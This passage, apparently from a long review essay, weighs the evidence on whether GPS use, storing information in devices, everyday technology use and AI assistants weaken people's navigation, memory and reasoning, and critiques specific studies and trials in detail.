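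This argument does not settle much, because it assumes that self-ratings track real ability, and in this sample they did not. People who rated themselves highly did no better in the eight-path maze and did worse on the re-paired trials in the other maze. A person who uses GPS a great deal may therefore navigate badly but believe that she navigates well. At follow-up, the correlation between GPS use and change in self-rating had a confidence interval from −0.92 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost any correlation.

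Other researchers have found the link that Dahmani and Bohbot did not. In nine of the eleven studies that Miola and colleagues reviewed on this point, people who used GPS more, or depended on it more, rated their sense of direction lower. One of the nine was the Montreal study itself, where people who felt more dependent on GPS rated theirs much lower (−0.58). That result comes partly from the dependence questionnaire, which asks whether people get lost easily without a GPS.

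In 2019, Ishikawa made a better attempt to separate the explanations by measuring spatial aptitude as well as asking about it. People who had used in-car navigation more over the years found their way less efficiently in a real environment and remembered the shape of the routes less well. This was true even after he allowed for self-rated sense of direction and for aptitudes such as mental rotation (imagining an object turning). But the navigation test had only three trials, so each person's score was not very reliable, and aptitude tests may miss whatever leads some people to avoid finding their own way.

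Also in 2019, Ruginski and colleagues proposed that GPS use might harm navigation by weakening spatial skills. In their data, frequent users were worse at mental rotation and at imagining a scene from another viewpoint, and this accounted for their poorer learning of a virtual campus. They measured GPS use only once, with a single question, so the data would fit equally well if people who are poor at these tasks choose to use GPS more.

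Topete, He and colleagues (*How is GPS used?*, 2024) tried to repeat the result with a fuller questionnaire. Dependence on GPS was not significantly linked to mental rotation among 188 students online, or to perspective-taking among 61 people in the laboratory. The 61 also took the virtual campus test, in which they followed set routes past eight buildings, then pointed towards buildings they could not see and placed all eight on a blank map. Those who depended more on GPS did worse on this test (−0.34), as in Ruginski's study.

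Topete and colleagues also asked what people used GPS for. Using it for turn-by-turn directions had a weaker link with campus scores (−0.23, not statistically significant), and using it to plan routes or check traffic had none. Either explanation predicts this pattern, because turn-by-turn directions take away practice and are also what a nervous navigator would want most. People who depended on GPS were more anxious about finding their way (0.43) and less inclined to explore (−0.28). Topete and colleagues point out that the two explanations may form a loop, in which people who lack confidence use GPS, get less practice, and lose more confidence.

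However, their participants reported using GPS less as a place became more familiar. The function they used most was the estimate of travel time and traffic, which a mental map could not supply.

Some studies find no loss of tested ability. In *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?* (2022), Yan, Li and colleagues showed 108 students a three-dimensional street map with one building marked in red. After 15 seconds the map vanished, and the students had 30 seconds to find the same building on a rotated view from above. Those who felt more dependent on GPS were as accurate and as fast as the rest. They tended to fix their eyes on more points as they searched, but across the whole group that link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A study of this size would miss a correlation as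 small as Miola's −0.18 more than half the time, and finding a building on a map is quite different from finding it on foot.

In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 895 British drivers aged 65 or over, 82% of whom used GPS. More frequent users rated their own orientation worse but did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. In the Montreal study, by contrast, lifetime GPS use was associated with test scores but not with self-ratings. The British result suggests that older people turn to GPS because they lack confidence, whatever their ability. Morrissey and colleagues note that these drivers may have formed their navigation skills before GPS became common. The result is therefore mild evidence against deskilling in people who learned to navigate without GPS, but it does not bear on never-skilling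 in people who have always had it. Topete and colleagues suspect that adopting GPS by the time one learns to drive does more harm than adopting it later, but they did not test this.

The clearest way to separate the explanations is to assign some people to use GPS and others not to, then compare their navigation skills later. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018) came closest to this in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*. They asked 17 people to navigate with GPS on smart glasses for at least three hours a week over three months, while 16 others walked without GPS. Afterwards, the two groups were equally good at finding their way and pointing to places in a virtual city with no map on the screen.

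The researchers also scanned people's brains before and after. Earlier work on London taxi drivers had suggested that years of demanding navigation enlarge the hippocampus, and the researchers wondered whether GPS might do the opposite. Connections between the hippocampus and some other regions weakened slightly in the GPS group and strengthened slightly in the control group. Of the 122 connections they tested, 15 changed significantly by the usual standard, compared with about six expected by chance, but none passed a stricter test that allowed for the number of comparisons.

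Fajnerová and colleagues did not assign people at random. They put those most willing to wear the glasses in the GPS group, and people who already wore spectacles in the control group. The glasses also caused a lot of trouble, and people walked or cycled with them guiding the way for only about 15 hours on average, too short a time to show an effect that takes years to appear.

Miola and colleagues searched the literature in December 2022 and found only two studies that followed people over time, Fajnerová's and the one in Montreal. The later studies by Topete and Morrissey each tested people once. No long-term randomised trial of how GPS affects navigation ability appears to exist, so nobody can yet say with confidence that GPS makes people worse at finding their way in general.

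### Guidance that teaches the route

If people learn little because they neither look around nor make decisions, different guidance might help. The simplest change is to name landmarks, so that the voice says to turn left at the church instead of in 100 metres. Wunderlich and Gramann tested landmark instructions in a real environment in 2021, and Morrissey and colleagues report that people who received them learned more about their surroundings. This is good evidence about learning one place, but it does not show that years of such instructions would preserve people's ability to find their way in another.

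Navigation aids that leave more decisions to the user have had mixed results. In Münzer's experiment, people learned the layout better with the map and compass displays but made more wrong turns. In 2013, Gardony and colleagues tested an aid that gave only the direction and distance of the destination, so people had to choose their own streets. It still impaired their memory of the place. The researchers attributed this to divided attention, since people had to keep switching between the aid and their surroundings. Presenting directions in a different medium may not be enough either. *Multisensory GPS impact on spatial representation*, a 2022 driving study in virtual reality, cites research in which people learned less with mobile maps, augmented reality or voice guidance than with no aid.

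People can also change how they use an ordinary navigation app. In *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses* (2024), Miola's group found that people who used GPS to orient themselves scored higher on a map task, although they also reported depending on GPS more. Checking one's position on the map may teach the layout, or people who like maps may be more likely to use GPS this way and to do well on the task.

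A phone can even give people practice at finding their way. *Hippocampal vascularization is associated with greater efficiency* (2025) describes an app that, over three weeks, showed 38 older people places on a map of a medical campus in Magdeburg and left them to find their own way there. A comparison group of 20 walked just as far without having to navigate, which helps separate the effect of navigating from the effect of walking.

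More demanding guidance would not suit everyone. Among the older drivers with weaker test scores in Morrissey's study, those who used GPS drove about 6,400 miles a year, compared with about 5,000 for those who did not. People who drive more have more reason to use GPS, so the device may not explain the whole gap. Still, a driver who would stay at home without turn-by-turn directions would probably lose more by giving them up than she would gain from practicing navigation.

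The balance is different where a wrong route can kill. Inuit travellers have traditionally found their way by wind, snowdrift patterns and the stars, and Dahmani and Bohbot cite work by Aporta and Higgs on the arrival of GPS. The direct line on the screen does not show whether the ground is safe to cross. A traveller who has learned only to follow that line cannot judge whether the route is safe even when the device works, and may not get home if the battery dies or someone jams the satellite signal.

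## Does storing information in devices weaken memory?

Phones now hold the telephone numbers, appointments, photographs and facts that people once kept in their heads or on paper. As with satellite navigation, people who worry about this may have different losses in mind. Someone may forget the particular thing she stored, such as a friend's birthday. Her memory may get worse in general, so that she struggles to learn new colleagues' names even though no device ever held them. Or she may lose the habits that let her manage without the device, such as rehearsing a number, trying to recall a fact before looking it up, or keeping a copy on paper.

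Experiments give fairly good evidence that people remember less of the information they store in devices, although they can avoid much of the loss if they know they will need the information. There is much less evidence on whether they forget how to manage without the devices, and no good evidence that storing information this way weakens their memory in general.

### The "Google effect"

Much of the debate goes back to four experiments that Sparrow, Liu and Wegner published in 2011. In three of them, people typed trivia statements, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, into a computer. Some believed the computer would save what they typed, and others believed it would erase it. Nobody could look at the file during the memory test. According to The Hechinger Report, students recalled fewer facts if they thought they could look them up later. When the computer saved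 the statements in folders, people tended to remember which folder held a statement even if they could not repeat it.

Sparrow and colleagues compared this to transactive memory, the way couples and coworkers divide up what they remember. One partner may remember birthdays and the other when the car needs servicing, and each needs only to know whom to ask. But nobody in these experiments used the internet, and the British Psychological Society pointed out that writing the statements in a notebook or telling them to a friend might have had the same effect.

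The remaining experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Students answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to show the colour, while holding a six-digit number in mind. They responded more slowly to words such as "Google" and "browser", especially after hard questions. The researchers took this to mean that the questions had made the students think of computers, so these words distracted them.

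Camerer and colleagues could not reproduce that result in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. Sparrow objected that they had shown each word too often, had given people one number to remember per block instead of one per word, and had used outdated words (she had collected her data in 2006, when people still knew the search engine AltaVista). Hesselmann took these objections into account in a new experiment in Berlin, reported in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a Google Stroop* (2020), and analysed results from 89 people. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds on average to respond to internet words and 825 to ordinary ones. The data were about five times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did.

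These failures cast doubt on the idea that people automatically think of the internet when they don't know something. They don't show that people remember stored facts just as well, because pressing a key for a colour doesn't test memory. But according to The Hechinger Report, researchers at a 2018 conference also described repeated failures to reproduce the typing experiments' finding that people remember deleted information better than saved information.

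In 2021, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz did find the effect, but only when a practice round had first shown people that the computer would keep their files. The effect disappeared when the practice round showed that saving was unreliable. McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* notes that Sparrow's participants had no practice round, so it is unclear why the later participants needed one. The later participants may have trusted an unfamiliar laboratory program less.

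Experiments with real searching are closer to everyday life. The Hechinger Report describes five experiments, published in 2021, in which some people found a web page through Google and others were given the same text to read. The searchers scored lower on a quiz about the text, and also did worse than people who reached the page by clicking a link, but they were at least as confident that they had learned the material. The researchers think that people store less in memory once they see how to find information again. Searching may also have taken some attention away from the text.

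Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles with 30,889 participants and reported a moderate average effect. This average is hard to interpret because individual results ranged from a *d* of −0.85 to one of 4.38, and many of the studies did not test memory. One of the clearest effects (*d* = 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.23 to 1.59) was on cognitive self-esteem, or how highly people rate their own thinking and memory. Gong and Yang also included a study of adolescents' problematic internet use and one of internet use in old age. They judged publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, only from the shape of a plot. They concluded that phones have a stronger effect than computers, but their analysis of what might explain the differences between studies did not include device type. The individual experiments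 on saving and searching are better evidence than this average.

### What offloading costs, and what it frees

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, measured the gain in performance and the loss of memory in the same people. Students saw an arrangement of 12 pictures of everyday objects on a tablet and rebuilt it by dragging the pictures into an empty grid. They could not see the original and their copy at the same time. A student could memorise several objects at each look, or look back for nearly every one.

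In the first experiment, half of the 172 students could look back instantly and half had to wait two seconds each time. After 20 patterns and two short tests of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds), all the students took a surprise test in which they rebuilt the patterns from memory.

| Average per pattern | Instant looks | Two-second wait |
|---|---|---|
| Looks at the original | 3.6 | 2.3 |
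| Seconds to copy it, not counting the waits | 49 | 55 |
| Objects later put back in the right place, out of 12 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The students who could look back instantly worked faster and made no more mistakes, but they remembered less. The gap in memory was a *d* of about 0.4, a small to medium effect by the rule of thumb. These students did as well as the others on the two working memory tests, so the difference was in their memory of the objects they had copied. This result is little evidence about lasting harm to memory, because nobody would expect copying 20 patterns to cause any.

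In a second experiment, with eight objects per pattern, the researchers warned half of the students about the memory test. Those students looked back less often and later put about one more object in the right place. In a third experiment, some students had to look back after every object. They later placed 1.8 of 12 objects correctly if they had not been warned about the test, and 4.2 if they had. The 4.2 was not significantly fewer than the 4.7 and 5.2 that students placed when they could choose how often to look, but the warned students who had to look back recognised slightly fewer of the objects.

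Grinschgl and colleagues suggest that looking back frees some mental capacity, which people can use for learning if they have a reason to. Students who had to look back after every object spent about 45 seconds on each pattern if they expected the test and 35 if they did not. Much of their gain in memory required giving up time that offloading had saved. An AI outage resembles the surprise test because it seldom comes with a warning. But the students took the test within the same session, so the experiments don't show how much either group would have remembered a week later.

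People also remember less of what they photograph. Henkel reported in 2013 that people recalled fewer of the objects they had photographed than of those they had not, along with fewer details and locations. A later study by Julia Soares, a doctoral student at UC Santa Cruz, also found that taking photographs impairs memory of the event (UC Santa Cruz, 2018). People may make less effort to remember what they trust the camera to record. Photography may also distract them, as the McGill office suggests, in which case they would remember less even if they never intended to look at the picture. A photograph can make up for some of this loss, as long as its owner can still open it.

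Storing information can also help people learn. In experiments by Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone, described in Scientific American, volunteers studied a list of eight words in a computer file, either saved the file or just closed it, and then studied a second list. Those who had saved the first file remembered more of the second list, presumably because they could stop holding on to the first list, so it interfered less. Saving didn't help when the first file held only two words or, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, when people thought the computer might lose the file. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) describes three further experiments that reproduced the benefit. In the third, people also remembered fewer of the words they had saved.

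Trust in a device therefore seems to affect both the benefit and the drawback of storing information in it. When people believe a device will keep something, they let themselves forget it, which helps them learn new material but leaves them remembering less if the device fails. If this holds outside the laboratory, people will have forgotten the most where their tools have been most reliable. Bainbridge made a similar point about automation that rarely needs human intervention.

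### How people decide to set a reminder

Effort strongly affects how much people offload. In Grinschgl's first experiment, a two-second wait cut the number of looks by about a third. People also offload more when a task is more demanding. *Get the unbalance right*, a 2026 paper on what people carry over from offloading to later tasks, summarises Gilbert and colleagues' work on reminders such as sticky notes. Reminders usually improve performance, but people tend to use more of them than they need.

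People who underestimate their memory can earn less by using too many reminders. Suppose a game pays 10 pence for each item a player remembers alone and 6 pence for each one she remembers with reminders. If she can remember 7 of 10 items alone, she earns 70 pence without reminders and at most 60 pence with them. If she believes she could remember only 5, she will expect to earn 50 pence alone, so she will choose reminders and lose at least 10 pence.

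Low confidence does seem to lead people to offload more. Gilbert found that people with poorer memories offloaded more, as did people who rated their memories lower. *Offloading items from memory*, a study of individual differences, notes that this was true even when people's confidence did not match their actual memory. Some people therefore rely on reminders because of a metacognitive failure: they have misjudged what they can do alone. Outside a game, it can still make sense to set more reminders than strictly needed, because an unnecessary alarm takes a few seconds, while forgetting a dose of medicine can be serious.

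### Forgetting how to manage without the store

The main evidence that people might forget how to manage without offloading is that it can become a habit. Research cited in *Get the unbalance right* found that people offload more if the task previously allowed it. Storm reports that people who use the internet to find some information become more likely to use it for other information. He argues that people who get used to searching retrieve facts from their own memories less often, and so miss some of the learning that comes from retrieval.

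In a 2022 study that The Hechinger Report describes, people recalled answers better if they thought about a question before searching, but four out of five preferred to search first. People may also not notice that they remember less. In experiments by Adrian Ward, people answered general knowledge questions alone or with Google and then rated their own mental abilities. According to PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory*, the findings suggest that searchers credit themselves with knowledge that came from the internet. People who make this mistake have little reason to prepare for an outage.

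But people who habitually store information in devices have not necessarily lost the ability to memorise it. Students in Grinschgl's study memorised much more when they had a reason to, even while the task forced them to offload as much as possible. This suggests that students, at least, can still memorise when they need to. Studies of this kind usually last about an hour. No study seems to have tested how well long-term users of phone reminders organise their lives without them, so nobody knows whether years of reliance weaken that ability.

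People who keep another copy of their information don't have to rely on memory when a device fails. A sheet of paper with ten telephone numbers on it would protect most people better than trying to memorise them. The cybersecurity firm Kaspersky, which coined the term "digital amnesia", found in surveys that only 29% of people backed up important information on their devices. As the McGill office points out, the firm sells security products, so it had an interest in alarming its customers.

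### Technology use and cognitive ageing

If devices reduced people's general capacity to remember, we would expect heavy users to do worse on cognitive tests as they age. The digital dementia hypothesis is that a lifetime of technology use harms the mind. The rival hypothesis, technological reserve, is that technology leads people to do things that preserve their abilities.

Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, tested both ideas by pooling 57 studies of 411,430 adults, who were about 69 on average when the studies began. People who used digital technology had 0.42 times the odds of cognitive impairment (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.52). If 20 of 100 non-users were impaired, about 10 of 100 users would be. In studies that tracked when people declined, users declined at 0.74 times the rate of non-users (0.66 to 0.84).

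The association persisted when Benge and Scullin allowed for wealth, health, education and similar differences, and when they kept only the best studies. In a later brief, *Does use of digital technologies help or harm* (2026), they explain that they also checked whether the results differed in studies that required people to use technology to take part, since this might have given technology users an advantage.

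Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, found a weaker association. They pooled 25 studies of internet use only, in which users had 1.49 times the odds of better cognitive function (1.31 to 1.70). Benge and Scullin's result converts to 2.38 on the same scale. Small studies with unfavourable results also seemed to be missing from the literature, and adjusting for them lowered the estimate to 1.11. The association was similar for social use, entertainment and practical tasks such as looking things up and banking, so people who used the internet to find information didn't do worse.

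Even the lower figure needs caution, because the studies differed so much that chance explains less than 1% of the variation between them, and nothing Wu and colleagues tested accounted for the rest. They also write that leaving out the weakest study made no material difference, but their chart of that analysis shows an odds ratio of 2.87, so either the statement or the chart must be wrong.

The main difficulty with all of these studies is that healthier, wealthier and better educated people are more likely to use technology. *Association between the use of information and communication technology and cognitive decline*, a study of older people in Japan, shows how much this can matter. Before adjustment, technology users declined at 0.37 times the rate of non-users. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, health, finances, earlier test scores and other differences, the figure rose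 to 0.73. Differences they did not measure might account for some or all of the remaining 27% reduction. The published confidence interval, 0.70 to 0.76, also looks far too narrow for a study in which only 123 people declined.

Among socially isolated people in the same study, technology users declined at 0.91 times the rate of non-users, compared with 0.63 times among people who weren't isolated. This may be because technology mainly helps people who use it to keep up with friends and family, or because people with active social lives are healthier and also use more technology.

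Cognitive decline can also lead people to use devices less. Someone in the early stages of dementia may find a new phone confusing and put it away, and Benge told Scientific American that the studies cannot rule out this explanation. In *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, an American study that followed people over time, those who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in memory for events. This would be expected if failing memory made shopping harder, although the result only just reached statistical significance.

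Studies of people who don't use technology find the same association, so they have the same problem. *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function*, a 2026 review, found 2.22 times the odds of reduced cognitive function among older people without digital access or skills. That figure pools only three long-term studies, at least two of which are also in Wu's review, so it adds little independent evidence.

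A randomised trial can avoid these problems. Gong and Yang cite one from 2009, in which Slegers and colleagues trained older people with no internet experience to use computers and the internet. They found no sign that the training helped or harmed cognitive ability. A single trial of new users cannot rule out a modest effect or one that takes decades to appear, but the result fits the suspicion that much of the association in the larger studies comes from who chooses to use technology.

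These studies make it unlikely that ordinary technology use causes a large decline in older people's thinking. They are less informative about memory, because most of the studies in Wu's review combined it with other abilities in a single score. They also measured general use of technology, and someone who video-calls her grandchildren every day may still remember all her appointments without a device. Most participants were middle-aged or older when smartphones arrived and had already spent decades remembering things without one. People who have had a phone since childhood may never develop the same habits, a form of never-skilling, but they are still too young for studies of cognitive ageing to show whether this happens.

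## How well do people reason after an AI assistant is taken away?

People can use a phone to remember a friend's birthday. An AI assistant can also write the card, work through a sum, interpret a difficult passage or draft an argument, so people can hand over much of their reasoning as well as their memory.

In randomised trials that take an assistant away, people who had just used one to get answers tended to do slightly worse than people who had practised alone, but students who had used one to study an unfamiliar topic did slightly better. None of the trials convincingly shows that people reasoned worse than they had before they used AI.

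### Three experiments that removed the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* describes three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. For the first 12, the AI group had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Then the sidebar disappeared, and they did the last three alone. The control group did all 15 alone.

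Participants saw the correct solution after getting a problem wrong, and they could press a button to skip a problem. Their pay did not depend on the number of right answers.

The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and some improvements. The third tested reading comprehension with 201 people. They read two short texts that disagreed, then chose which of four statements best described how one author would respond to the other. They answered five of these questions with or without the assistant, then three more alone.

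The scores below are averages for the last three problems in each experiment.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Reading | 168 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The AI group solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. It also skipped more, but that difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment.

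The first experiment has the largest gap and is the least trustworthy. To leave out people who couldn't do fractions, Liu and colleagues removed anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group could get the practice problems right by copying the assistant's answers. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group (26%) and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3%).

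If the AI group had as many people who struggled with fractions as the control group, about 44 of them stayed in the analysis. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the other 141 would have averaged about 0.75, as high as the control group. Under that extreme assumption, the uneven exclusions could account for the entire gap.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged this problem and designed the second experiment to address it. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and the researchers removed people who solved none of them or failed the attention check. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to those problems and removed it before the final test, so both groups saw something disappear from the screen. The exclusions were now nearly equal, and the gap shrank from 0.17 to 0.06.

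A gap of 0.06 on three problems means the AI group solved one fewer problem for every five or six people. The published *d* is 0.20, slightly more than the rounded scores imply. Among people who solved all three easy problems, the AI group averaged 0.78 and the control group 0.85, so the gap doesn't seem to come from weaker people in the AI group.

The reading experiment found a larger gap, but it had so few participants that the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large (the confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.11 to 0.73).

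### Lost skill or missed practice?

Liu and colleagues worry that sustained AI use could erode people's abilities. Their experiments don't show erosion, because the control group spent the first part of each experiment practising. In the second experiment, people in the control group did 11 fraction problems and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake. Many people in the AI group copied answers from the AI, so they practised much less. The experiments also had no group that neither practised nor used AI.

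Comparing people with their own earlier scores doesn't show erosion either. Between the easy problems and the final test of the second experiment, the control group's average score rose by 0.01 and the AI group's fell by about 0.04. All the easy problems took one step, but two of the three final problems took two or three steps, so a small fall is about what one would expect from people who learned little before a harder test.

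Two details of the design may also have helped the control group. One of the three final fraction problems repeated a practice problem. The control group had already worked on it, whereas many in the AI group had probably copied the answer, so the score partly measures memory of that problem. In the second experiment, the researchers encouraged the control group, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper, so some people in the AI group may have reached the final problems with nothing to write on.

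In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. Those who mainly got answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%.

This looks like evidence that hints do less harm than answers, but people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 people who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, against 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. The most likely explanation is that people who were good at fractions, or who enjoyed them, didn't bother with the assistant. The groups had scored about the same on the three easy problems, but a test that short and easy would miss many differences in skill and motivation.

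### Giving up sooner

Part of the gap may come from people being less willing to keep trying when a problem is hard. Liu and colleagues suggest two ways AI could weaken this persistence.

One way is by changing how long people think a task should take. Someone who has watched an assistant solve a dozen problems in seconds may find two minutes of work on paper unreasonably slow, though it would have seemed normal an hour earlier. Each problem she hands over makes the next one feel more tedious to do herself, so the habit could reinforce itself.

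The other explanation is metacognitive. People find out what they can do by struggling with a problem and sometimes succeeding. Someone who has copied 12 answers hasn't had that experience, so she may assume that the next problem is beyond her and give up.

The experiments did not test either explanation, and skipping accounts for only part of the gap. A skipped problem counted as unsolved, and in each experiment the difference in skipping was about half the difference in solving. Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, about half the gap would remain. Some people may also have given up by typing a careless answer, which would not count as a skip on the fraction problems. In the reading experiment, any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip.

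People also had little reason to persist, since they earned the same for skipping a problem as for solving it. A worker whose job depends on the result would probably try harder during an AI outage. But she may have used an assistant every day for years, which could weaken her persistence more than ten minutes of use does.

The researchers also tested people immediately after removing the assistant, so some of the gap may come from that disruption and shrink within minutes. An immediate test can miss harm too, because people who have learned badly may do well for a few minutes and then forget. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

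### Maths lessons in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes a trial in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 high school students in about 50 classes. The results counted towards the students' grades. A journal published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher went over a topic the class had already covered, students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT, or with a version of that chatbot that gave hints.

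This table shows the control group's average score, out of 1, and what the estimated effects imply for the others.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Open chatbot | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. These percentages look large because the scores were low to begin with. The exam scores fell by about 5 marks out of 100, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, close to the gap in Liu's second experiment.

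The hint-giving chatbot more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to exam scores. It prevented the harm, but students learned no more than they would have with a textbook.

The tutoring chatbot differed from the open chatbot in two ways. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, so it seldom misled anyone. It also had instructions to ask students for their own working and never to reveal the full solution. Because the study changed both at once, the exam scores alone can't show which one mattered.

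Bastani and colleagues asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. But they found no clear sign that students did especially badly on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong, as we would expect if its errors had taught them the wrong method. They also found that students mostly just asked the chatbot for the answer, so they concluded that the main problem was copying. Liu's experiments support that explanation, because their assistant had the correct solution to every problem and the AI group still did worse. So a more accurate chatbot probably would not have solved the problem.

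Students misjudged how the chatbots affected them. Those with the open chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, and those with the hint-giving chatbot wrongly thought they had done significantly better.

This trial can't separate lost skill from missed practice either. Teachers had taught the topics before, so some students could already do the problems, but nobody tested them just before they practised. The exam took place in the same session as the practice, so it is unclear how long the gap lasted.

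### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit from an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing technique CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the laboratory groups could use AI, and about 70% of the students in them did. The other groups could use only search engines, Wikipedia and the library. Everyone then took a short test with no help.

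Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. When the students returned about a week later, they were unexpectedly given another test and essay, again to be done without help. The AI group scored 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the control group, which averaged 50.0%, and graders rated its essays 0.24 standard deviations higher.

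Neither result from the second session quite reached statistical significance. Chance alone would produce a test gap that large about 7% of the time. The benefit probably lasted a week, but the study doesn't firmly establish that.

Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules of the first test, and when Contractor and Reyes left out everyone who admitted it, the gain fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating on that test can't explain the later gain.

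Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomised trials in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it. They also found an average gain, of 0.19 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Many of the studies used tutoring systems that researchers had designed to help students learn, so this average is not a good guide to the effect of ordinary chatbots.

### Why the trials disagree

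The trials gave people different things to learn. People get better at fractions by solving problems, so an assistant that supplies the answers removes the practice. Someone learning about carbon capture mainly needs to understand an explanation, and a chatbot can provide one and answer questions about it. The Middlebury tests also covered facts and concepts, and did not measure whether students could solve a new kind of problem or reason better in general.

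The students also used AI differently. At Middlebury, 56% of those with access asked the chatbot to explain something. Among those who used it, 61% only worked with it, 9% only had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. In Turkey, students mostly asked for answers. Incentives may partly explain the difference, since Middlebury students knew that a test would follow and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students' exam results counted towards their grades.

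Contractor and Reyes found that students who had the chatbot do the work submitted much better first essays than the control group, but a week later that advantage had disappeared. These students' test scores were 0.24 standard deviations below the control group's, while students who had worked with the chatbot scored 0.24 above it. This fits the idea that students benefit from explanations but not from finished answers. However, only about six students delegated the work, and students chose how to use the chatbot, as in Liu's study. Several trials that assigned different forms of help at random give better evidence about which ways of using AI preserve skill.

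How long people spend on a task also matters. The Middlebury students had 35 minutes, and both groups used about 33 of them. The AI group spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish sooner, so Contractor and Reyes caution that their result does not mean widespread use of AI will increase learning. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the harm to exam scores was concentrated among AI users who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did just as well in the exam.

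*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) also suggests that AI reduces the time students spend studying, as well as the knowledge they build. It analysed millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, comparing problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Nobody randomly assigned these students to use AI, so the result is less certain than a trial's. But the students were working as they normally would, and the data cover almost three years, whereas most of the trials lasted less than an hour.

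An experiment with logic puzzles suggests that people's own effort may matter. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, 124 adults used clues to put six objects in order. They worked alone, then spent 20 minutes with or without AI help, then worked alone again. Each request for help revealed one object's position and deducted a fraction of a point. The researchers randomly assigned people to no help, help with a small deduction or help with a larger one.

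All three groups tended to improve. By the end, people without AI were placing 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. This order fits the idea that easy help reduces learning, but the evidence for a difference between cheap help and no help was weak, since chance would produce a gap that large in the expected direction about one time in ten. In the final phase, all three groups were equally accurate, but people who'd had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who'd had none.

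The share of time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted how much they improved, but the number of times they asked did not, once the researchers allowed for initial ability and effort. Someone who asked often, but only after trying hard, might therefore learn as much as someone who asked once at the start. But people chose when to ask, so those who tried longest may have been the most motivated learners.

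Several other trials found little difference either way. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), AI help improved people's play in a game but gave them no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. People who explained their thinking to the assistant in at least 40% of their messages did better alone than people who had never had AI (*d* = 0.59). Putting their reasoning into words may have helped them learn, or people who reason carefully may be more likely to explain their thinking. In a randomised study of 117 university students that Riva and colleagues review, ChatGPT improved essays but did not significantly change how much the students learned or how well they could apply it elsewhere.

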